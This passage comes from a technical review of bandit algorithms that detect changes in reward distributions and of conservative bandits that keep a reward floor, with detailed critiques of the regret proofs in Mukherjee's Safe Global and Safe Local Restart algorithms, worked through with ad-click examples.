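where Δ is the smallest of the largest shifts at each breakpoint. If one breakpoint moves no arm by more than 0.1, the bound is 100 times what it would be without the denominator.

### When every arm changes

Mukherjee and Maillard avoid forced pulls by assuming that every changepoint is global, so a change can be detected from any arm's rewards. They had medical uses in mind, such as a virus that becomes resistant and responds differently to every drug, where extra trials of a bad treatment would be dangerous. Avoiding forced pulls is also attractive under a reward floor, because they use up the budget.

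The paper proposes two algorithms. UCBL-CPD checks every split of the data for a change and doesn't need to know T or G. ImpCPD needs to know T and checks only at selected times, which saves computation. When all optimality gaps and changepoint gaps are only just large enough to detect, the regret bounds are √(GT) log T for UCBL-CPD and √(GT) for ImpCPD.

They also prove bounds that depend on the optimality gaps. ImpCPD's bound is roughly the sum of log T divided by the optimality gap, over all suboptimal arms and all segments. This sum grows in proportion to G, but only logarithmically with T. With a million visitors, six ads, four changes and optimality gaps of 0.4, it is about 860 if we ignore constants, while √(GT) is 2,000. With more than about 30 changes, √(GT) is smaller. Algorithms with forced exploration can't obtain a logarithmic bound, because their scheduled pulls alone add regret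 on the order of √T.

A change can be formally global and still be hard to detect. Suppose the ad on display falls from 0.60 to 0.59 while another rises from 0.2 to 0.9. With intervals of 3.68/√N, detecting a shift of 0.01 takes well over 100,000 pulls, so the learner is no better off than with a local change. Mukherjee and Maillard allow undetectable changes like this one only if the changes before and after it are large on every arm.

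### The separation assumption

Most of these proofs require the changepoints to be far apart. If an ad's mean reward goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and back before the detector has enough pulls, the learner may never notice, and the next comparison mixes data from three segments. The proof for GLR-klUCB therefore assumes that each segment lasts at least twice as long as the detection delays at the changes on either side of it. Under this assumption, with high probability, each change triggers exactly one alarm, which comes before the next change.

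For three arms and four evenly spaced breakpoints with shifts of 0.3, the paper's formula for this condition requires a run of about 42 million rounds. Besson and colleagues' own simulations had between 5,000 and 100,000 rounds, so their theorem covers none of them. GLR-klUCB still did well, often while missing changes. On a problem where one arm changed at each of four breakpoints, it restarted about twice in 20,000 rounds, and its regret was less than half that of the version of UCB that ignored changes. The theorem can't explain this result, because its proof assumes that the learner finds every change. Besson and colleagues suggest that a better analysis would count only the changes a learner has to detect to keep its regret low.

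Mukherjee and Maillard make weaker assumptions. They require the detection delay after each changepoint to be at most a fixed fraction of the next segment's length, and they allow an isolated change to go undetected.

### Unknown and unimportant changes

AdSwitch (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) needs neither G nor a separation assumption. As Besson and colleagues describe it, the learner eliminates arms that look bad and keeps testing them for changes of different sizes. It picks each size with probability proportional to that size, then pulls the eliminated arm about 1/size² times in a row. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a test for a shift of 0.4 takes about six pulls, while a test for a shift of 0.1 takes about 100 and happens a quarter as often. Because each test uses a fresh block of pulls, it can find a change even after the detector has missed earlier changes.

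The regret bound is of order √(GAT ln T), with no penalty for small changes. But the number of calculations grows as T⁴. For six ads and 10,000 visitors, it takes on the order of 6 × 10¹⁶ steps, compared with about 6 × 10⁸ for GLR-klUCB. Besson and colleagues could run only a simplified version, for 5,000 rounds, and its regret was about five times that of the version of UCB that made no adjustment for changes.

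Counting every change can also make a problem look harder than it is. If an ad with a mean of 0.2 drops to 0.1 while the best ad stays at 0.6, G rises by one, but the learner doesn't need to respond. In 2022, Joe Suk and Samory Kpotufe replaced G with the number of significant shifts. An arm counts as bad once it has trailed the best arm by a total of more than about √(An) over some stretch of n rounds. A significant shift occurs when every arm has become bad since the last significant shift. Until then, the learner can stay with an arm that is still acceptable. With six ads, an arm that trails the best by 0.1 per round becomes bad after about 600 rounds, and one that trails by 0.01 after about 60,000.

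Zhang reports that Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, has a regret bound of √(A(S + 1)T) up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of significant shifts. S is never larger than the number of times the best arm changes and can be far smaller than G. META doesn't need S as an input. Tracking only significant shifts works less well when there is a floor. If the default ad's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.55 while another ad's stays at 0.9, there is no significant shift, but the floor now rises faster. A learner that tracks only significant shifts could miss this change.

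### Modular procedures

Earlier papers each analysed one bandit algorithm paired with one detector. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, showed how to prove a regret bound for many such pairs at once. In their procedure, the learner makes forced pulls of every arm in turn and follows an ordinary bandit algorithm in between. The bandit algorithm does not use the rewards from forced pulls, so its own regret proof still applies. If the detector raises an alarm on any arm, the whole procedure restarts.

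The regret then splits into four parts: the cost of false alarms, of detection delays, of forced pulls, and of running the bandit algorithm afresh in each segment. The last part shows another way in which √G arises. If the algorithm's regret over n rounds is √(An), then G + 1 segments of equal length cost

(G + 1)√(AT/(G + 1)) = √(A(G + 1)T).

With four changes, this is about 2.2 times the regret of a single run without changes. The full bound is of order √(GAT ln T), again if the changes are far apart and large enough to detect.

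*DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to problems with very many actions. A more general version, *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), proves one theorem for several reward models. The learner limits its forced pulls to a small set of probe actions, chosen so that any detectable change alters the mean reward of at least one of them. If ten features determine the click rates of 100 ads, ten suitably chosen ads are enough. The user doesn't have to supply the number, size or timing of the changes, but the guarantee assumes that they are large enough and far enough apart.

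Here too, the main simulations do not closely match the theorem. For 50,000 rounds and ten probes, the schedule in the 2026 theorem leaves about 166,000 rounds between cycles of forced pulls, if the logarithm in the formula is natural. The 2025 schedule leaves about 21,500, but with nine changes the average segment lasts about 5,000 rounds, so most segments would have at most one cycle. The version used in the simulations with a finite set of actions also monitors the bandit algorithm's own pulls, and most alarms probably come from those. The good results in these simulations are therefore evidence for restarting after an alarm, but they provide little evidence about regular forced exploration.

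In a separate experiment where the detector used only forced pulls, Gerogiannis and colleagues compared probing in a fixed order with a rule that favours the probes showing the strongest signs of change. With 50,000 rounds, the rule reduced the average delay from 1,624 to 1,030 rounds and raised the number of detected changes from 5.1 to 6.3 out of 9.3, while regret stayed about the same. With a million rounds, the delay fell from 7,482 to 3,288 and regret fell by 13%. Even the shorter delay of 3,288 rounds would be long for a company that must stay above a floor.

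The table lists the bounds that depend on the number of changes, omitting constants. The entries for UCBL-CPD and ImpCPD are for the special case described above.

| Algorithm | Must know G | Conditions on changes | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted and sliding-window UCB | yes | minimum size | A√(GT) ln T |
| CUSUM-UCB, M-UCB | yes | minimum size, far apart | √(GAT ln T) |
| Exp3.R | no | minimum size | GA√(T ln T) |
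| UCBL-CPD | no | global, far apart, undetectable ones isolated | √(GT) ln T |
| ImpCPD | no | global, far apart, undetectable ones isolated | √(GT) |
| GLR-klUCB | no | far apart | √(GAT ln T)/Δ² |
| AdSwitch | no | none | √(GAT ln T) |
| META | no | none | √(A(S + 1)T), times logarithms |
| Detection-augmented procedures | no | minimum size, far apart | √(GAT ln T) |

Exp3.R is the only algorithm in the table whose bound grows in proportion to G. The first three rows come from Besson et al. and from Mukherjee and Maillard, who differ on some logarithmic factors. Besson et al. also found mistakes in the published proof for CUSUM-UCB. The proof applies a standard inequality to a random number of observations, but the inequality holds only for a fixed number.

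### The MASTER method

MASTER, which Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo introduced in 2021, once seemed to solve the problem more generally. It wraps around an existing bandit or reinforcement learning algorithm and needs no information about the changes. It starts copies of the algorithm at random times and runs them for different lengths of time. It uses two tests to compare the rewards with what the algorithm should earn if nothing changes, and restarts if the difference is too large.

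In practice the tests almost never trigger. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, compared the largest value that each test statistic can take with the smallest possible threshold. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither statistic can exceed 1. Over T rounds, the threshold for the stricter test is at least

54(log₂ T + 1) ln T / √T.

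With 10,000 rounds, this is about 71. It falls below 1 only at about 1.24 billion rounds. The other test has a factor of 18 instead of 54, so by the same calculation it could trigger from about 80 million rounds. These are the most favourable cases. With the settings Wei and Luo propose for bandits, even two arms require at least 143 billion rounds. Gerogiannis and colleagues conclude that at realistic run lengths MASTER behaves like an algorithm that restarts at random. MASTER's regret bound is also larger than T, and therefore uninformative, up to about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds.

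In April 2026, *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) raised a more basic objection by reporting an error in MASTER's regret proof. MASTER uses independent random draws to decide when to start copies of the algorithm. One lemma conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of these draws, but then uses the original probabilities. The rest of the regret analysis depends on this lemma, and Gerogiannis and colleagues know of no way to repair it. They work on competing methods, so they have an interest in the result, but the threshold calculation is easy to check. The bound may still be true, but for now a proven bound of order √G without knowledge of G has to come from other algorithms, such as AdSwitch and META.

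### Bounds that depend on noise

Every bound in the table depends on a count of changes. Apart from those for GLR-klUCB and META, the bounds treat a shift of 0.01 like a shift of 0.5. Any bound that uses G also becomes useless if means drift a little in every round, because G is then close to T. Zhang's paper of October 2026 instead measures the total amount of change, B, by adding up the largest shift in any arm's mean from each round to the next. It also measures noise, Q, by adding up the largest reward variance in each round. If the learner knows upper limits on both, the best achievable worst-case regret is, up to one logarithmic factor,

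A + √(AQ) + (AQBT)^(1/3) + √(AT) · min(B, √B),

capped at T. The terms are the costs of trying each arm once, of estimating fixed means from noisy rewards, of tracking moving means through noise, and of monitoring arms that might improve.

With a million visitors, six ads and four shifts of 0.4, B = 1.6. If the noisiest ad always has a click rate near 0.5, Q is about 250,000, and the last three terms are about 1,200, 13,400 and 3,100. For a few abrupt changes, √(GAT) is smaller, at about 4,900, but Zhang's bound has the advantage of also covering steady drift. Without noise, the two middle terms disappear and the 3,100 for monitoring remains.

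A small limit on total change reduces the need for monitoring. If no mean can move by more than 0.05 over the whole run, an ad that is 0.4 worse than the best can never catch up, and the learner can drop it for good. A learner with a strict floor could then save its budget for the few ads that might still become the best.

The algorithms behind the upper bound restart on a fixed schedule, without raising alarms. When total change is small, the learner first eliminates clearly bad arms and then limits the influence of extreme rewards. It must know B and Q to set the schedule and to decide which arms it can safely drop. Zhang leaves open whether a learner that knows neither could benefit from low noise in the same way.

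## Algorithms that do both, and their regret bounds

Mukherjee developed two algorithms by combining the budget test from Conservative UCB with the confidence scan that Mukherjee and Maillard had used without a floor. Safe Global Restart (SGR) assumes that every arm changes at once, while Safe Local Restart (SLR) allows some arms to stay the same. Neither needs to know how many changes there will be or when. The formulas below come from Mukherjee's May 2022 preprint, which contains several misprints. Some of them affect how the algorithms behave.

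### Safe Global Restart

The learner pulls every arm once. After that, it does the following in each round t:

1. It computes a confidence interval for every arm from the rewards since the last restart.
2. It finds the UCB arm, J, among the K alternatives.
3. It calculates the estimated budget on the assumption that it plays J now.
4. It plays J if the estimated budget is at least zero, and the default arm otherwise.
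5. It runs the confidence scan on every arm's rewards since the last restart.
6. If the scan raises an alarm for any arm, it erases the observations of all arms, including the default, and sets the estimated budget to zero.

The interval for an arm with N pulls since the restart is

observed mean ± √(2 ln(4 log₂(t + 1)/δ) / N).

For 10,000 visitors and δ = 1/10,000, this is at most 5.13/√N on either side, compared with 3.68/√N in the earlier example of the scan. If an ad's mean rises by 0.4 after 1,000 pulls, the alarm takes about 470 more pulls of that ad instead of 170. Like Wu and colleagues' intervals, these are twice as wide as they need to be for clicks.

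The inequalities in the pseudo-code for the scan are reversed. As written, the learner raises an alarm if the older interval's lower end is below the newer interval's upper end, or if the older interval's upper end is above the newer interval's lower end. At least one of these is true of any two intervals, so the learner would restart in every round. The error is harmless because the proofs rely on Equation 10 in the text, which states the inequality correctly.

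### The estimated budget

The budget formula needs more care. Equation 7 in Mukherjee's paper is

Σₛ L(s) + L_J − (1 − α)tU₀,

where the sum runs over the rounds before t. L(s) is the lower end, in round s, of the interval for the arm played in that round. L_J is the current lower end for J, and U₀ is the upper end for the default arm. The next display, equation 8, has the upper end of J's interval in place of L_J. A cautious learner should use the lower end, and the proof does.

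The difference matters most just after a restart, when J may have no observations and its interval runs from minus infinity to infinity. A test that uses the upper end then lets J pass however little the learner has saved, while a test that uses the lower end never lets J pass, so the learner plays the default arm forever. Conservative UCB avoids this problem by replacing negative lower ends with zero. SGR must either do the same or pull every arm again after each restart.

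Equation 7 also differs from the formula used in the proof, because it values past default pulls at the lower end of the default arm's interval and the floor at the upper end. Wu and colleagues had avoided this by combining the two into a single term, (N₀ − (1 − α)t)U₀. Mukherjee's proof treats the two expressions as equal, but they can differ greatly. Suppose α = 0.1, the default ad has a mean of 0.5, and there is no noise. With the combined term, and negative lower ends raised to zero, the start-up can try a new ad again after about 60 rounds. Under equation 7 it has to wait about 90,000 rounds, because each default pull counts as a loss until the interval is narrow. The regret bounds are for the version with the combined term, so anyone implementing SGR should use that one.

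Another problem is that J always comes from the alternatives, so the learner never settles on the default arm even if it is the best. Suppose the default ad has a mean of 0.6, the best alternative has a mean of 0.5, and α = 0.1. Each pull of the alternative uses 0.04 of the budget, and each default pull adds 0.06. The learner uses the budget whenever it has any, so in the long run it shows the alternative to 60% of visitors, and its regret keeps growing by an average of 0.06 per round. Letting the default arm compete in step 2 would fix this. Without that change, the bounds can hold only if, in every segment, some alternative beats the default.

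### The reset to zero

Setting the budget to zero discards whatever surplus the learner has earned. If it has shown an ad with a mean of 0.6 to 10,000 visitors while the default's mean was 0.5, the surplus is about 1,500 clicks, enough to pay for 6,000 trials of an ad with a mean of 0.2. After the alarm it has to start saving again. Mukherjee notes that in practice the learner could carry the surplus over, and chose the reset because it simplifies the analysis. (The reset also cancels a deficit, which matters for whether the learner really keeps the floor.)

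The printed formulas don't quite implement the reset. In equation 8, the sums still begin at round 1, even though the intervals now begin at the restart. A learner that recalculated the budget this way in the next round would undo the reset and use the new default mean to compute the floor for all past rounds. For the reset to work, both sums must also begin at the restart, as they do in the analysis of each segment.

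### Safe Local Restart

If only some arms change, the learner can miss a change in an arm it has stopped playing, so SLR reserves a share γ of rounds for forced exploration. In every block of ⌊K/γ⌋ rounds, it plays each of the K alternatives once, in consecutive rounds. Mukherjee suggests γ = √(log T / T). With five alternative ads and 10,000 visitors, γ is about 3%, and each ad gets one forced pull every 164 rounds.

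The learner makes a forced pull only if the estimated budget is at least zero. Otherwise it plays the default arm and skips the forced pull instead of postponing it. The budget test uses J's lower end even when the forced pull goes to a different arm, in which case the learner does not test the arm it is about to play. After an alarm, the learner resets the budget to zero but erases only the observations of the arm that triggered the alarm.

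SLR's bound grows in proportion to G rather than √G because γ stays fixed throughout the run, unlike the share in Besson and colleagues' GLR-klUCB.

### Detection delay and separation

The analysis of SGR depends on a quantity d_g, an upper limit on the number of rounds between changepoint g and its alarm. Equation 11 defines it, rounded up, as

d_g = K + 4K(B/c² + B/c₀² + N₀).

Here c is the smallest changepoint gap among the alternatives, c₀ is the default arm's changepoint gap, and B = 16 ln(4 log₂(T/δ)). The first two terms in the brackets are the numbers of pulls needed to notice the change in an alternative or in the default. N₀ is the number of default pulls that the floor may require in the meantime:

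N₀ = (1/(αμ₀)) Σᵢ B/max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ).

This is Wu and colleagues' count of default pulls, computed with the means after the change. The factor K appears because the learner may divide its pulls among all the arms, so any one arm can take K times as long to get enough pulls.

Suppose the start-up has a million visitors, α = 0.1 and δ = 1/T. Every ad's mean moves by 0.4. After the change, the mean is 0.6 for the best ad, 0.2 for each of the other four alternatives, and 0.5 for the default. B is then about 81. Noticing the change takes about 507 pulls of an alternative or the default, while N₀ is about 32,500. In total, d_g is about 670,000 rounds, and 97% of that comes from N₀.

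The proof also assumes that the gap between consecutive changepoints is at least twice the larger of the two neighbouring d_g values. In this example, a run with one change would need about 2.7 million visitors, half of them before the change. Mukherjee calls the assumption mild and standard. Besson and colleagues make a similar assumption, but their delay has no term for the floor, which makes up nearly all of Mukherjee's delay in this example.

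The appendix gives two other versions of d_g. In one, K multiplies only the B/c² term, which reduces the delay in the example to about 142,000 rounds. In the other, the width of a confidence interval replaces B. The printed definition of B has δ inside the inner logarithm, while the confidence intervals have it outside. Moving δ outside would raise B from 81 to about 291 and increase all the delays by the same factor. The calculations below use the printed definition, which gives shorter delays.

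A more serious gap is in Mukherjee's Lemma 3, which is supposed to guarantee the alarm. The lemma defines a good event in which the older and newer intervals don't overlap, so the alarm goes off. Partway through the proof, the definition changes to one in which the intervals contain the true means. That event rules out false alarms, but it doesn't ensure that the alarm ever goes off. For example, if the learner has shown an ad only twice before a change, the scan can never detect that change.

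GLR-klUCB avoids this problem through its forced pulls, which guarantee enough data on every arm both before and after a change. SGR makes no forced pulls, but it usually has enough old data because the learner tends to keep playing its most-played arm after a change. If that arm has, say, 10,000 old pulls and its mean moves by 0.4, the scan will detect the change. A complete proof would have to show that this happens with high probability in every segment.

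### The regret bound for Safe Global Restart

The proof divides the regret around each changepoint into five parts:

- **A:** pulls of the alternatives between the previous alarm and the change
- **B:** default pulls over the same period
- **C:** pulls of the alternatives between the change and its alarm
- **D:** default pulls between the change and its alarm
- **E:** the cost of runs in which an alarm comes too early or too late

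Parts A and C cover rounds in which the estimated budget is at least zero, and parts B and D cover those in which it is negative. Part E should be small because the intervals are rarely wrong. But the paper's limit on the probability of a mistimed alarm is GK log(log T), which is about 13 for five ads, one change and a million visitors. A limit above 1 on a probability is useless, but a smaller δ would fix this without widening the intervals much, since their width grows only with the square root of log(1/δ).

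Mukherjee then defines three "hardness" terms for each arm i. Δᵢ is the arm's optimality gap in the segment, cᵢ is the arm's changepoint gap, and Δ_max is the largest optimality gap of any arm.

- **H1** = max(1/Δᵢ, Δᵢ/cᵢ²). This is the regret from pulling a worse arm until the learner can drop it, or for as long as the detector needs, whichever is greater.
- **H2** = Δᵢ/c², with c now the smallest changepoint gap of any arm, including the default. This is the regret from pulling arm i while the learner waits for the alarm.
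- **H3** = Δ_max/max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ). Divided by αμ₀, this is the regret from the default pulls that pay for exploring arm i.

Theorem 2 states that SGR's expected regret is at most of order

Σ_g [Σᵢ (H1 + H2) + (1/(αμ₀)) Σᵢ H3 + (K/(αμ₀′)) Σᵢ H3′] × log(log₂T / δ).

H1, H3 and μ₀ refer to the segment before changepoint g, and H2, H3′ and μ₀′ refer to the segment after it. The table shows the size of each term in the example above, using the means after the change for both segments to keep the comparison simple.

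| Term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ΣH1 | worse arms, before the change | 20 |
| ΣH2 | worse arms, between change and alarm | 11 |
| ΣH3/(αμ₀) | default pulls before the change | 160 |
| KΣH3′/(αμ₀′) | default pulls between change and alarm | 800 |

The logarithm multiplies every row by about 17. The floor accounts for almost all of the bound, and most of the floor's share comes from the time between the change and the alarm. Actual losses may not follow this pattern, because the delay used in the last row combines several worst-case assumptions.

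H3 has Δ_max in the numerator where Wu and colleagues' formula has Δ₀, so the bound counts a default pull as if it were a pull of the worst arm. Mukherjee repeats Wu and colleagues' point that a small α does little harm when the default arm is nearly optimal, but with Δ_max in the numerator, the bound grows as the default arm gets closer to optimal. If the default ad's gap falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the sum of H3 over the five ads rises from 8 to 404, because the best ad's denominator is Δ₀. The proof correctly uses Δ₀ for part B but replaces it with Δ_max one line later. Keeping Δ₀ would restore the third term to Wu and colleagues' form.

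The sums over changepoints also leave out the last segment, from the final alarm to the end of the run, so the bound would be zero if there were no changes. Extending the sums by one segment corrects this and replaces G with G + 1 in the bound.

The last step of the proof also contains a mistake. It adds the delay d_g once for every arm, as if the learner could play all of them in the same round, and then loses some of the resulting factors of K. The learner plays one arm per round, so its regret during the delay is at most d_gΔ_max. Substituting equation 11 into this bound gives terms of order KΔ_max/c² and (K/(αμ₀′))ΣH3′, each times B. These are nearly the second and fourth terms of the theorem, with Δ_max in place of Δᵢ in H2. The form of Theorem 2 therefore looks right, provided that the alarms come within d_g.

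### The regret bound for Safe Local Restart

Theorem 3 has the same structure but counts changes separately for each arm. (The lower bound in the paper is also numbered Theorem 3.) H2 now contains only the arm's own changepoint gap, because a change in one arm is no longer evidence of a change in another. A new term, γT, accounts for the forced pulls. With γ = √(log T / T), it equals √(T log T), or about 3,700 for a million visitors.

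The delay for a change in arm i is

K/γ + (4/γ)(B/cᵢ² + B/c₀² + N₀).

Dividing by γ makes sense because forced pulls are rare. But the terms in Theorem 3 that come from this delay lack the factor 1/γ, which is about 269 for a million visitors. The proof includes the delay in the regret, and the result is supposed to follow from substituting the delay's value, but the factor is missing from the final line.

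Besson and colleagues keep the corresponding factor, and they get their √T bound by balancing the regret from forced pulls against the regret from detection delays. Theorem 3 as printed includes the regret from forced pulls but not the regret from detecting changes late when those pulls are rare. Taken at face value, the theorem implies that γ should be close to zero, but the learner would then almost never notice a change in an arm it had stopped playing.

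The printed theorem leaves out a factor of 1/γ in the floor term. As printed, that term grows like log T/(αμ₀) for each change, which is about 276 for a million visitors if we leave out the factors of K. Restoring 1/γ turns this into √(T log T)/(αμ₀), or about 74,000. The floor then multiplies the main √T term by 1/(αμ₀) instead of adding a small amount to it.

In the earlier example, the restored delay is about 36 million rounds, while the run lasts only one million. Even that delay may be too short. Each ad gets one forced pull every K/γ rounds, so n pulls take nK/γ rounds, but the second part of the formula lacks this factor of K, which Besson and colleagues' delay includes.

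Some of this added regret comes from skipping forced pulls when the budget is negative. If every default pull falls on a round reserved for exploration, N₀ default pulls can cancel N₀ forced pulls, and replacing them takes about N₀/γ rounds. If the learner instead postponed the forced pulls until its budget allowed them, the default pulls would delay the alarm by about N₀ rounds. The floor might then add a separate term to the regret again, but nobody has published a proof for that version.

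### The corollary and the price of safety

To compare the algorithms with earlier work, Mukherjee sets every optimality gap and every changepoint gap to √(K log T / T) and takes δ = 1/T. Corollary 1 then gives bounds of order

- GK√(KT log T) + G log T/(αμ₀,min) for SGR
- G√(KT log T) + G log T/(αμ₀,min) for SLR

where μ₀,min is the default arm's lowest mean in any segment. For the unconstrained GLR-klUCB, Mukherjee quotes GK√(KT log T) with global restarts and G√(KT log T) with local ones. The claimed price of safety is the difference, which is one additional term of log T/(αμ₀,min) per changepoint. With four changes, a million visitors, α = 0.1 and a default mean of 0.5, it comes to about 1,100, compared with 33,000 for SLR's other term. Mukherjee concludes that the combined problem is no harder than either of the problems it combines, as long as the changes are far enough apart.

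The corollary doesn't follow from the theorems as printed. The check takes only a few lines, though it isn't in the paper. At the chosen gaps, H1 and H2 both equal √(T/(K log T)), and H3 equals 1. Adding H1 and H2 over about K arms and G changes, and multiplying by log T, gives an order of

GK × √(T/(K log T)) × log T = G√(KT log T).

For the default pulls, the sum of H3 over the alternatives is K, and the last term in Theorem 2 multiplies this sum by another K, which gives GK² log T/(αμ₀,min).

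| Bound | Main term | Floor term |
|---|---|---|
| SGR, as printed | GK√(KT log T) | G log T/(αμ₀,min) |
| SGR, by substitution | G√(KT log T) | GK² log T/(αμ₀,min) |
| SLR, as printed | G√(KT log T) | G log T/(αμ₀,min) |
| SLR, by substitution, without restoring 1/γ | G√(KT log T) | GK² log T/(αμ₀,min) |

So the printed corollary adds a factor of K to SGR's main term and drops K² from the floor term of both algorithms. With K² restored, the regret added by the safety constraint in the example rises from 1,100 to about 27,600, nearly as much as the main term. A floor term without K can't be right in general, because Wu and colleagues' lower bound for a single segment is already of order K/(αμ₀) when α is small.

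The separation assumption can't hold at these gaps either. With a million visitors and five alternatives, √(K log T / T) is about 0.008. This makes d_g about 66 million rounds in the example, or about 32 million if K multiplies only the first term. With δ in the right place in B, d_g exceeds 128T however long the run is, so no problem with even one change meets the corollary's conditions.

The corollary's main term is also trivial at these gaps, because every learner meets it. If no arm is worse than the best by more than √(K log T / T), no learner can lose more than T times that amount, which is √(KT log T). A company that showed only the default ad and never checked for changes would meet both the bound and the floor. A proper gap-independent bound must also hold for large gaps, but the corollary covers only gaps of this size.

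### Comparison with unconstrained algorithms

The figures for GLR-klUCB in this comparison are not Besson and colleagues' latest. Besson and Kaufmann (2019), in *The Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test meets klUCB*, an early version of their paper, had a bound that grew in proportion to G when G was unknown. The later version, which Mukherjee cites as the source, has the √G bound already described for global restarts. For local restarts with A arms in all, its bound is

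(Σₐ √Gₐ) √(AT ln T)/Δ²,

where Gₐ is the number of changes in arm a and Δ is the smallest change in any arm. If every arm changes at every changepoint, the sum is A√G, so the local bound is A times larger than the global one.

Mukherjee attributes the extra K in SGR's bound to global restarts erasing every arm's history, and writes that this mirrors an observation by Besson and colleagues. But Besson and colleagues found the reverse, and describe their guarantees for local restarts as "essentially worse" than those for global restarts. Local restarts do have the advantage of a less strict separation condition, since it applies only to successive changes in the same arm. In Besson and colleagues' simulations, the two versions performed about equally well.

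By 2022, a √G regret bound was also the standard for algorithms that don't know G. Suk and Kpotufe (2022), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, credit Auer and colleagues with achieving it first. The gap between G and √G is unrelated to safety, but it is hidden when Mukherjee's algorithms are compared only with a bound that is also linear in G.

### A bound for each segment

A more direct calculation suggests what the price of safety should be when every arm changes at once. Suppose that every change triggers one alarm and that the learner starts Conservative UCB afresh after each. Wu and colleagues' worst-case bound for a segment of n rounds is √(Kn log T) + K log T/(αμ₀). Adding this up over G + 1 segments gives at most

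√(K(G + 1)T log T) + (G + 1)K log T/(αμ₀,min),

plus the regret during the delays. For the example with four changes, these two terms are about 18,600 and 6,900. The floor again adds a separate term for each segment, as in Theorem 2, because the learner has to pay for exploration again after every restart. The main term now grows with √G. If the learner kept its surplus instead of resetting the budget, the floor term could be smaller, since the earnings from one segment could pay for exploration in the next.

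This sketch leaves out false alarms and depends on the missing step in Lemma 3 to limit the delays. The method of Gerogiannis and colleagues accepts any bandit algorithm designed for fixed rewards, including Conservative UCB, but its proof doesn't carry over directly because its forced pulls follow a schedule that doesn't depend on the budget. Under a floor, the learner would have to check the budget before each forced pull, so the delays would depend on how quickly it could build up budget. The sketch also assumes that the learner's budget estimate is reliable, although between a change and its alarm the estimate still relies on rewards from before the change.

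## Whether the floor holds between a change and its detection

Mukherjee writes in the preprint that both algorithms "ensure that the safety constraint is satisfied", and makes much the same claim in the abstract in the conference proceedings. But the preprint's numbered theorems and its corollary are all about regret, and a learner can have low regret and still fall below the floor. The appendix restates Wu and colleagues' theorem, including a line labelled "Safety Constraint", but none of Mukherjee's own theorems has such a line.

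A theorem about the floor would have to say that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σₛ μ(Iₛ, s) ≥ (1 − α) Σₛ μ(0, s) for every t from 1 to T,

where μ(i, s) is the mean of arm i in round s and both sums run from s = 1 to t. This is Wu and colleagues' constraint with means that can change. Using means is reasonable even though Mukherjee writes the constraint in realised rewards. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers a floor that compares the learner's realised rewards with the baseline's, in a setting where actions also affect later situations, and calls it "impossible to achieve".

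### What a regret bound says about the floor

A regret bound does give some protection. The best arm earns at least as much as the default arm, so after any number of rounds

budget ≥ α × (default arm's earnings so far) − (regret so far).

Suppose α = 0.1, the default ad's mean is always 0.5, and the learner's regret over a million visitors is 30,000. Dynamic regret never goes down, so the regret so far is at most 30,000 in any round. The budget after t rounds is at least 0.05t − 30,000, but this lower bound is positive only after round 600,000. Before that, the learner could be far below the floor. Mukherjee's bounds are also on expected regret, so a few runs could still be very bad.

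The regret proof uses only the estimated budget and never compares it with the true one. It treats the rounds between a change and its detection as a source of extra regret. Mukherjee allows for extra pulls of the default action in those rounds, but the learner makes them only if the estimated budget falls below zero.

The paper checks the floor only in the proof of Lemma 5, which limits the number of default pulls within a single segment. One step of the proof is that if the learner has played the default arm in at least a share 1 − α of all rounds, those pulls meet the floor by themselves. This is true only when the default mean is constant. Suppose α = 0.1 and the learner shows the default ad to 900 visitors at a mean of 0.1. The default's mean then rises to 0.9, and the learner shows an ad with a mean of 0.2 to the next 100 visitors. It has earned 110 clicks, which is below the floor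 of 162. The algorithms would order these pulls differently, but the step in the proof doesn't depend on the order.

After a global restart, the learner uses only new data, so Wu and colleagues' argument applies until the next change begins another blind interval. If every change set off an alarm immediately, the floor would hold in each segment, and adding up the segments would show that it holds for the whole run.

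### When the ad on display gets worse

The calculations below use Mukherjee's formulas but are not in the paper. They leave out noise, so observed averages equal the averages of the true means.

Many missed changes are harmless. If an alternative improves, the learner earns more than it estimated. If the default ad gets worse while the learner is showing something else, the floor rises more slowly than the learner estimates. A missed change is dangerous when the ad on display gets worse or the default ad gets better.

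Suppose first that the mean reward of the ad being shown falls. Let α = 0.1 and the default ad's mean be 0.6, so the floor rises by 0.54 a round. The learner has shown an ad with a mean of 0.8 to 1,000 visitors, which added 260 to the budget. The ad's mean then drops to 0.4. With the confidence scan's narrower intervals, detection takes about 170 more pulls, as calculated earlier for a shift of this size. Each pull reduces the budget by 0.14, or 24 in total, which leaves 236. With the wider intervals in Safe Global Restart (SGR), detection takes about 470 pulls and reduces the budget by 66.

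The old data do distort the estimate here. Equation 7 counts each pull at the lower end of the ad's interval at the time of the pull. After 100 pulls at the new mean, the ad's average is still 0.76 and its lower end is about 0.61, so the next pull counts as 0.61 though it is worth 0.4. The learner would calculate a gain relative to the floor while making a loss. Over 470 pulls, these errors add up to about 154, but the margins the learner subtracts for uncertainty total about 360 by then, so the estimate is still too low overall.

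The formula in the proof of Lemma 5 handles a fall better because it effectively counts the ad's actual clicks and subtracts a margin, so a fall shows up in the estimate straight away.

This matters when the change comes early. Suppose the ad had only 200 pulls before its reward fell. Those pulls added 52 to the budget, but with so little old data the alarm would take about 690 more pulls, which would reduce the budget by 97. A learner that kept showing the ad until then could end up below the floor. A learner that counts clicks and is given the default's mean would return to the default ad after about 50 of those pulls, because its estimated budget would turn negative. The true budget would still be almost 60. For this kind of change, then, the budget test protects the floor even when the detector is slow.

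### When the default ad gets better

A rise in the default's mean is much more dangerous. Suppose the default ad's mean is 0.3, α is 0.1, and the only other ad has a mean of 0.5. Each showing of the other ad adds 0.5 − 0.27 = 0.23 to the budget. If the default's mean then rises to 0.9, the floor rises by 0.81 a round, and each showing of the other ad takes 0.31 out of the budget.

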